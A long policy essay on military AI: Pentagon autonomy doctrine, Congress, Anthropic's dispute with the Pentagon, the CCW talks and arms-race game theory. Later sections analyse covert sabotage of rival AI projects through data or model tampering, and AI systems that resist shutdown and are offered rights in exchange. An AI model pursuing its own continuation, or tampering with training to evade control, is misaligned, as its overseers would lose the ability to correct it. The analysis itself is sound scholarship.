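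They go further in a chapter on the future, forecasting that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere they warn against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and say that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. They also call for unambiguous ethical guidelines but do not supply any.

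A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This denial concerns the present, so it is compatible with the forecast. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review some defensive weapons that "select and engage" objects. The denial can be true only if the official did not count such weapons as AI.

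The doctrine appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent such errors, for instance by checking targets against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This supports the claim that AI can save civilians, but the AI would do so by giving a person better information before a decision, and only if that person had time to review it.

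### Controllable by whom?

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, requires both faster adoption and controllable systems. These aims can conflict because testing takes time. The memorandum gave officials 120 days both to change purchasing rules so that the most advanced models arrive quickly and to submit standard methods for testing them. An agency that met both deadlines could start buying faster while its test methods were still under review.

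The memorandum is most specific about who may control a system. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

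This rule protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind during a battle, and from an enemy who breaks into the supplier's computers. It also removes one way to stop a faulty system. If an AI malfunctioned, its makers might notice first and know best how to correct it, but they would need official approval before acting. The government can manage that risk by keeping its own experts and off switch, so the rule makes it more important to staff monitoring teams. The American privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects on other grounds, accusing the administration of paying only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

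Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but the committees need not tell the public.

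### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as The Straits Times reported. He named the project to build it after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. Vincent (2026) adds that France later won the war, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

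The command is still mostly a plan. According to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and Congress may have to pass legislation to give it its own budget and buying powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful. The project's leaders wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

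Neither the announcement nor the memo changes how much human approval a weapon needs. The command's task is to build and supply cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and "unmanned" covers remotely piloted drones as well as those that pick their own targets. But an army with more drones than pilots must either leave some on the ground or let each person supervise several. The Army has ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. If those guns or missiles select their own targets, the existing directive would normally require senior review.

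A new command's general, budget and careers will also depend on autonomous weapons. Its officers may be the first to learn the weapons' faults, but they will have less reason than other officers to recommend doing without the weapons.

### Rules that Congress may write

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so its critics in Congress want the rules set in law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such rules into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out some of what that phrase requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its action. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to record the data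 and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

The records would help assign responsibility, since investigators could see whether an officer, a sensor or a programmer caused a bad strike. A strict reading of the demand for supervision would prohibit drones from choosing targets beyond radio contact, which is the main military use for such weapons. The committee probably did not intend that, because it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A looser reading would count supervision before launch, which is close to what the directive already allows.

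The bill would also put the existing review process into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it. But the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions would go to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The draft forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. In the few minutes before enemy missiles arrived, a president could therefore decide to launch using a list of targets that an AI had drawn up. It is also unclear how the draft's ban on AI launch decisions would apply to the proposed American "dead hand". Supporters of that system could argue that the president had made the decision beforehand, while opponents could reply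 that the machine decided whether the conditions for it had been met.

None of this is law yet. The House of Representatives passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The Senate's rules might survive a delay, because they largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Democrats won both chambers in November. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

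### Anthropic's two refusals

While Congress debated, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit by contract how the military used them. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). American forces used its models on classified networks, including for operations against Iran, so the company did not object to military work in general. It refused two uses, which its terms called "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

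Hegseth's January strategy ruled out such terms. He told officials to use models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications, and to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, as an appeals court later described it. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared its products a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered their removal from its systems within 180 days.

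Both sides' arguments concerned AI's reliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon feared that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse to work in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government offered as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. This is the always/never dilemma again, because the Pentagon worried that the system might fail when ordered to act and the company worried that it might kill when it should not.

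The Pentagon also has a good argument about authority. A supplier that can forbid an operation shares in command, but voters cannot remove its directors after a defeat as they can remove a government. Yet "any lawful use" rules out only what the law already forbids, and American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had agreed to that term, the limit on how the Pentagon used Claude in weapons would have come mainly from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes, can waive and was soon to revise. The argument for leaving the decision to elected government is stronger when the legislature has set a limit.

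Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make important operations fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The majority held that the law requires only a reasonable belief that the product is a risk, and it did not find that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

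Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

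The two courts had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier in this way, not whether it should use autonomous weapons. For now the government sets the limit. Even an Anthropic victory would give suppliers little power to keep military AI under human control, because the Pentagon deliberately buys from several of them. A company that refuses loses the contract to one that accepts, so its refusal prevents a use only if every capable competitor also refuses. The designation makes that less likely by showing other suppliers what they could lose. Anthropic claims that it has cost the company billions of dollars.

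### Each side's evidence about the other

American officials often justify delegation by pointing to what rivals are doing. In his memorandum, Trump accuses unnamed competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Senior defence officials have said that the United States might be "compelled" to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The obvious objection is that competitors can make the same argument by citing the American targeting doctrine, and that each government's suspicion then gives the other grounds for its own.

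Public evidence of rivals' practice only partly supports Trump's accusation. Ukrainian specialists have recovered Russian drones that provide physical evidence, although Moscow has not confirmed how they work. Russia has argued at the UN that each state should choose its own form of human control, which would rule out very little. The public evidence on China is mostly about what is said and written there. Chinese military writers endorse human control more firmly than American doctrine does, though some recommend more autonomy where jamming is likely. None of this shows that either country has given up command of its military AI, let alone the power to shut it down. American intelligence agencies may know more. The same memorandum orders them to prioritize studying foreign military AI and the policies that govern it, so the government could test its own claim, though perhaps not in public.

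Britain and Israel, both American allies, also leave open how much they might delegate to machines. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. But it allows people to exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand, as the captain did with the guns, as well as by watching it in real time. Israel's military describes human approval at each stage of its present targeting, but that description doesn't promise the same for later weapons. A government could quote the flexible parts of either country's policy to accuse it of lacking restraint, or the rest to defend it.

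Even good evidence of what a rival is doing would not always justify copying it. In the two-state game, a state's best choice depended on its rival's conduct only in the stag hunt. A government that says it must release interceptors from human control because China has done so may have good reason to release them whatever China does. If it gives the same reason for full release, China's recklessness still does not make the government's own AI any safer.

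However, the game includes only victory and disaster as outcomes that matter. A government that thinks it wrong for machines to choose whom to kill might keep to that principle until it faced defeat by an enemy that let them. Its choice would then depend heavily on the facts about the enemy.

The April doctrine gives a different reason, which an adversary would find harder to remove by showing restraint. It refers to adversaries' "advances in AI", not to their neglect of human control. If China kept an officer in control of every shot but built much faster planning software, it would still have made such an advance, giving American planners a reason to remove their own officers.

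## The view that restraint can be agreed or enforced

Some researchers and diplomats think rival states can restrain one another despite the temptation to cheat. Most of them favour agreements, with whatever compliance checks armed forces will tolerate. Others doubt that an agreement would stop a state close to building superintelligence, and would rely on the threat of sabotage instead.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

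States most readily give up weapons they can do without. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of destabilising relations between states. Most states have renounced poison gas, but the nuclear powers keep their much more horrible weapons because they are far more useful. Bullets that leave glass shards in the body, where X-rays cannot find them, have no comparable military value.

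An agreement must also be workable. Lamberth and Scharre look for a clear rule, armed forces that can obey it, a way to check on the other side, and few countries whose consent matters. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded some complicated missile treaties, but only two governments had to agree, and the treaties limited what they built in peacetime rather than what their troops did in battle.

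Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The protocol forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban is based on a laser's purpose rather than its power, and new technology might have made a power limit pointless. The lasers were also easier to give up because armies did not yet rely on them. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success so far.

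The protocol has no inspectors, however, and they would have struggled to check compliance. A laser built to measure distances can also damage eyes, and nobody can tell from the device what its designer intended. The ban has probably lasted because few armies wanted the weapon, so it is weak evidence that states would keep a similar promise about a weapon they wanted badly.

By these standards, a ban on interceptors that fire without approval has almost no chance, because they save lives, attack machines rather than people, and are already used by Ukraine. A ban on weapons that select people as targets has better prospects, because many people find such weapons repellent and armies have other ways to attack soldiers. But these weapons are valuable to an army when the enemy has jammed its radio links, and dozens of countries have drones they could convert.

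Few states are able to let an AI direct a large military operation, so a ban on handing command to AI would need the agreement of only a few governments. But handing over command could be very valuable, and planning software inspires less revulsion than a drone that hunts people. Fear of an accidental war might still motivate states to agree to a ban. Compliance would be very difficult to verify, because states cannot watch how a rival's headquarters uses its software.

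Full release should be the easiest option for governments to renounce, because most would want to keep an off switch for their own sake. A government could show that it has some control by shutting down a data centre in front of foreign observers. The observers would learn that the switch worked that day, but not whether a copy of the AI was running elsewhere. An agreement against full release would matter mainly for a desperate government, which would also be the most likely to break it.

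### What inspectors could learn

Since an army can remove human approval with a software update, the more promising checks rely on evidence that is harder to change. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a record of each attack, including who ordered it, and give a treaty organisation a digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record. It reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If a missile hit a hospital, investigators could demand the record and check whether anyone had changed it since the army submitted the fingerprint.

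Investigators could check a random sample of records instead of opening every one. If one strike in ten had no human approval, a sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one violation. If only one strike in a hundred lacked approval, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Times in the records could also expose careless approval, for example by showing that an officer approved 300 targets in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each.

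All this assumes that the army kept honest records. Software could enter an approval that no person gave, and the army could leave out a strike. Investigators might catch some omissions by matching wreckage to the records, but a fingerprint cannot prove that a named officer was in the room, let alone thought about the target.

Inspectors can find computing sites more easily than lines of code. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, so inspectors might notice a large training project if they could count chips and measure how heavily they were used. That would help with an agreement to limit automated AI research, but much less with one on weapons, because a finished model needs far less computing power to run than to train. Inspectors who saw the chips at work could not tell from that alone whether the model was sorting supply requests or choosing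 targets, or whether anyone approved its choices.

A limit on computing power also weakens as engineers find ways to get the same results with less of it. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, work that needed 10,000 chips when states signed a treaty would need 625 three years later. States would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring many more civilian data centres under inspection.

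Another approach is to restrict something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. Several Cold War treaties worked similarly, limiting whole classes of missile because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A forbidden drone would be evidence of a breach whatever software it ran. But armies would also have to give up piloted drones, which neither Russia nor Ukraine would do during their war.

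States could instead limit the types of target a released weapon may attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot predict. After a strike, investigators could sometimes tell from recovered code which objects a drone had learned to recognise, as Ukrainian specialists did after the attack in Zaporizhzhia. Evidence that a drone had been trained to find people would strongly suggest a breach. It would be harder to judge a case in which a drone trained to find trucks killed a farmer beside his tractor. The cause could be a machine's mistake or an operator's order, and perhaps only a pattern over many attacks could show which.

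Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, including how an armed ship signals that it may use force. A destroyer's crew could see whether a rival's uncrewed ship kept its distance without knowing how its software worked, though they couldn't know whether it would still do so after the next update. These rules would be most useful for preventing accidents in peacetime, when both navies want to avoid them.

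### Two pledges between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made two promises about human control, and neither appears to include any checks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", their countries' first such statement. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and reports that China's official summary echoed the point. As worded, the statement covers the decision to launch but not the AI that might detect an attack or recommend a response, a gap like the one in the Senate's draft ban.

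If the American account is right, Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then described the agreement as a rule against launching any major military operation "without a human being involved" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

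Read narrowly, the promise extends the 2024 pledge from nuclear weapons to handing command to AI, and does not restrict interceptors. Read broadly, it would cover every military decision an AI makes, and neither army could follow it without changing how it fights. Even the narrow version leaves room for dispute over what counts as human involvement. In its April targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and an official could argue that a person who monitors is involved.

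The evidence for the promise is also thin. Bessent described it in an interview, and Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Bessent denied that the pledge conflicted with competition. He said the race to build the best AI was a separate matter, in which the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". He has a point, because a country can have the better model and still require a general to approve its plans. But as each side's AI improves, that side loses more time by waiting for the general, so success in the race makes the pledge harder to keep.

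The pledges may still be worth having. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control tends to build on earlier agreements, as American and Soviet treaties led to further ones. An officer who objects to handing operations to an AI can also cite his own president's promise. But a rival can learn almost nothing from the pledges about what happens inside the other side's headquarters.

### What the Geneva talks decided

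Wider agreements need the consent of many more governments. In February 2026 Spain hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in La Coruña. Its non-binding declaration affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and called for testing, training and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

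Governments have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others support. Agreement is still possible, since the same forum produced the ban on blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, describes the weapons at issue as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A treaty on that basis would cover the release of weapons, but not planning software that starts an operation using weapons with human operators, or an AI that nobody can shut down.

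The experts finished their work on 4 September 2026 and agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine transcript). In August, before the text was final, the ICRC (2026) had considered the elements a strong enough basis for negotiations but wanted to add prohibitions that go beyond existing law.

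The review conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November and immediately stalled when Russia blocked the agenda, demanding that observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The conference ended early on 21 November, after deciding to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews reports that the group of experts may recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and that a binding protocol remains possible.

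About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, but the evidence about what each country did differs.

Russia's opposition is the best documented. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final decision. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, partly confirmed the account. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, he said that "some delegations" had objected to the word but did not name them.

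The United States also opposed binding rules and instead proposed a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States, like Russia, had argued that existing law was sufficient. Løvold's headline blames Washington along with Moscow for the outcome. American opposition to binding rules is clear, but it is less clear whether the United States would have blocked the word "negotiate" if Russia had accepted it.

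Israel took the same legal view in a 2024 submission to the UN, calling existing international law a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons. It also voted against a resolution calling for negotiations in October 2026, as did the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Its role in the last days of the conference is harder to establish. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes activists blaming Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language and does not mention Israel.

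The October resolution passed with 163 votes in favour. China was one of nine states that abstained, and a French analyst described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. In September its delegate had supported the continued development of rules, provided that everyone accepted any new mandate. That condition could not be met while Russia was objecting, so China's support did not commit it to a new mandate.

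A draft from the last scheduled day asked states only to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The adopted version is somewhat stronger because it calls for an instrument and sets a date. But the experts must work by consensus, so any state that refused to negotiate in 2026 can still block a binding text in 2028.

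Whether an agreement is legally binding may matter less than the delegates' all-night session suggests. Lamberth and Scharre find that a deal's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it. Countries have broken binding treaties in wartime, while an informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success. Even without a formal agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons. In these cases, as with the laws of war, states showed restraint mainly because they feared retaliation. Negotiating a binding treaty can still help, because it forces governments to settle what the rule means.

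Some campaigners want to move negotiations out of the CCW and write a treaty with willing countries. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also stigmatise them, but the countries most likely to use them would be outside it, and their neighbours would have the same reason to leave.

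### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence should be easier to stop than the record in Geneva suggests. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should conclude that racing is a mistake.

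Katzke and Futerman give three reasons against racing to build superintelligence. A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong motive to attack before the leader finishes, so the race may cause the war that the leader wanted to be ready for. Haste makes loss of control more likely, and then neither country wins. Even if the leader succeeds, the few people who command a superintelligence could use it against their own country's institutions, so a democracy that wins the race might not remain a democracy. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and race only if it expects its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

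The risk of an attack can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the first row of the earlier table, a state scored 60 if it alone released its AI and 50 if both states held back. Suppose the same scores apply to racing, but a state that races alone provokes attacks that lower each side's expected score by 15. Suppose also that neither attacks if both race, because neither is falling behind.

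| Type of game | Both hold | It races, rival holds | It holds, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack expected | 50 | 60 | 20 | 30.1 |
| Lone racer provokes attacks | 50 | 45 | 5 | 30.1 |

Racing alone now scores less than holding with the rival, so a state that trusts its rival should hold. But on these numbers, it should hold only if it thinks its rival is at least 83 per cent likely to do the same. If the expected loss from an attack were below 10, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

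Talking might not create that trust. A state that has decided to race scores 45 if its rival holds and 30.1 if its rival races, so it too wants its rival to hold. It would therefore make the same promises as a state that planned to hold, and its rival could learn little from them. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation therefore depends on checks that can distinguish a state that plans to race from one that plans to hold. The most promising check is monitoring large computing sites, at least while superintelligence needs a lot of chips.

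The argument is strongest against people who expect total victory. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". If he meant this literally, he should expect China to see it too and consider desperate measures. A general who expects AI to give only a solid advantage in the next war can reject the argument, because a rival that is not left helpless has much less reason to attack. The ordinary contest over drones and planning software is of this kind, so the trust dilemma offers little help in deciding whether to release weapons from human control.

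The assumption that leaders act rationally also requires more than Katzke and Futerman's starting beliefs. Leaders must recognise the danger as well as the advantage, and a leader who thinks the risk of losing control is near zero has one less reason to stop. A government that thinks it is far ahead may hope to finish before its rival can react. The danger to democracy gives Americans a reason to hold back, but China's leaders might see concentrated power as a benefit. Their reasons to hold back would then have to be the risks of war and loss of control.

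### Sabotage instead of inspectors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to enforce restraint that does not depend on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Each state expects this, so none should try. They argue that the great powers are already roughly in this position, whether or not anyone has announced it.

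Intelligence agencies first spy on rival AI projects to learn how far they have progressed and where they are vulnerable. The state then tells its rival which kinds of project would provoke an attack. If the rival continues, the state starts with covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers might quietly disrupt the training so that the finished AI performs badly. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes are the last resort against the data centre itself, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think they would probably be unnecessary. Beyond that, the state can threaten other things the rival values.

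Such a threat can deter even if the sabotage might fail. In the earlier game, a lone racer gained 10 points over mutual restraint. Suppose sabotage cancels that gain and also destroys equipment and work worth another 10. Racing stops being worthwhile once sabotage is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. If sabotage would destroy 40 points' worth, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Large AI projects are expensive and take years to replace, which strengthens the case for MAIM.

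Critics object that nobody knows which project should trigger an attack. AI may do a fifth of a laboratory's research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, with no obvious place to draw a line. Each state might then draw it to expose its rival's work to attack while protecting its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard highly automated AI research as the most destabilising kind of project. They want states to clarify what would provoke them and to use inspections to distinguish such projects from ordinary AI work. A vague line may deter a cautious government, but it could tempt an ambitious one to test how far it can go.

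Hidden projects pose a different problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the largest data centres to be hard to conceal because they need so much power and so many workers. Burying one would add years and enormous cost. This argument is persuasive for a project that needs a giant site, but less so for a new method that gets the same result from fewer chips, or for work spread across many ordinary data centres. Sabotage could also come too late, for example if a rival needs three months to discover a breakthrough and prepare an attack but the project needs only two to exploit it. A government that fears being too late may attack on weak evidence and hit a project that threatened nobody.

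The hardest objection is that sabotage could escalate. If hackers disable a state's power plant, the state may not know whether the attack is limited to its AI or begins a wider war. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments agree beforehand on the steps of escalation, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would help, but they don't solve a basic problem with covert sabotage. A victim that thinks its training failed by accident won't learn of the threat and will try again, while one that knows who was responsible may retaliate. Tampering with an AI could also damage the safeguards that keep it under control, causing the disaster that sabotage was meant to prevent.

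Sabotage delays a rival's AI project without producing a settlement, since the rival can repair its data centre and start again. Hendrycks and his co-authors see the threat of sabotage partly as leverage to obtain inspections, because a state that lets its rival inspect its work has less reason to fear an attack based on a mistake. If inspections followed, MAIM would support the kind of agreement Katzke and Futerman want. Without inspections, each government would have to keep attacking or accept that its rival might finish its project.

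MAIM also works only while each side's most advanced projects remain vulnerable. No government likes that, since a rival that can disable an AI to prevent a bid for dominance may also be able to disable it at the start of a war. In his June memorandum, Trump already told agencies to rule this out for AI that American forces depend on. A state could leave its research sites exposed while protecting its military systems, but only if it kept the two separate, which is harder when the Pentagon wants suppliers' newest models in service almost at once.

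## The view that a state should bargain with its AI

The writers who favour treaties or sabotage treat AI as equipment that governments own. A few others ask how to deal with an AI that has its own goals and could resist a shutdown. One answer is for the state to offer the AI something it could use, such as computing time, legal standing or freedom from shutdown, in return for its help. Freedom from shutdown is full release, but the state would grant it in exchange for help rather than to gain speed.

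A state has no need to bargain with a tool that follows orders, and little to offer an AI that could easily overpower it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) therefore concentrates on the systems in between, whose goals conflict with people's and which could do great harm but might lose a fight. Suppose a defence ministry is losing a war and relies on such an AI to plan its operations. The ministry suspects that the AI could produce better plans, but can't prove it or replace the system in time. Offering the AI something in return for better plans might then work better than ordering it to produce them.

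### Why people and an AI might fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory of why states fight even though war is wasteful. He thinks people and AI systems of roughly human ability would be unusually likely to fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war.

People and an AI might disagree over who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If people put their chance of winning at 80 per cent and the AI puts its own at 60, people expect 0.64 of the total from fighting and the AI expects 0.48. These add up to 1.12, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such errors because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and because no earlier war between people and AI offers a guide. He also expects many people to assume that an AI will always be docile, which means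 putting their own chance at 100 per cent. They would then offer the AI at most a fifth of the total, and an AI that gave itself more than a one-in-four chance of winning would prefer to fight.

Power might also shift, because AI systems keep improving, sometimes suddenly. Terms that an AI accepts this year may look poor to it next year, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack first, as a declining state does. Some bargains themselves shift power. Goldstein counts a deal over an off switch among them, because an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker. If a state instead removes a switch in exchange for something, the AI becomes stronger, and the state may no longer be able to enforce the rest of the deal. It still could if it had offered an hour of computing time.

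Shifting power is one reason a state and its AI could not trust each other to keep a bargain, even if both were honest. Another is that they would have few obvious limits to observe once fighting began. Human enemies can recognise a river or a ban on gas as a limit, and each can spare the other's cities in the hope of saving its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing site. The list would work badly for a military AI that ran on the army's own computers, since the state could not destroy those without disarming itself.

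Goldstein's other remedies include better measurement of what AI systems can do and limits on how fast they improve. Better measurement would help a state in any case, but a government bargaining with its AI to beat a rival would find it hard to accept limits on improvement.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner may delete at will. In their model, people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each side scores 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it scores 5,000 and the other scores zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

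Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be fragile. Owners would still take most of the AI's work, and the right would have to leave the AI with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. If a lone attack is worth 5,000, owners could give up that much and still do better than by leaving the AI alone. If it is worth 3,999, they would keep less than 3,000 and do better to leave the AI alone, but then the AI would do better to attack. People would also lose something whenever they honoured the right, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it once the loss grew.

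Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each side gains 3 points from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking, so both have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

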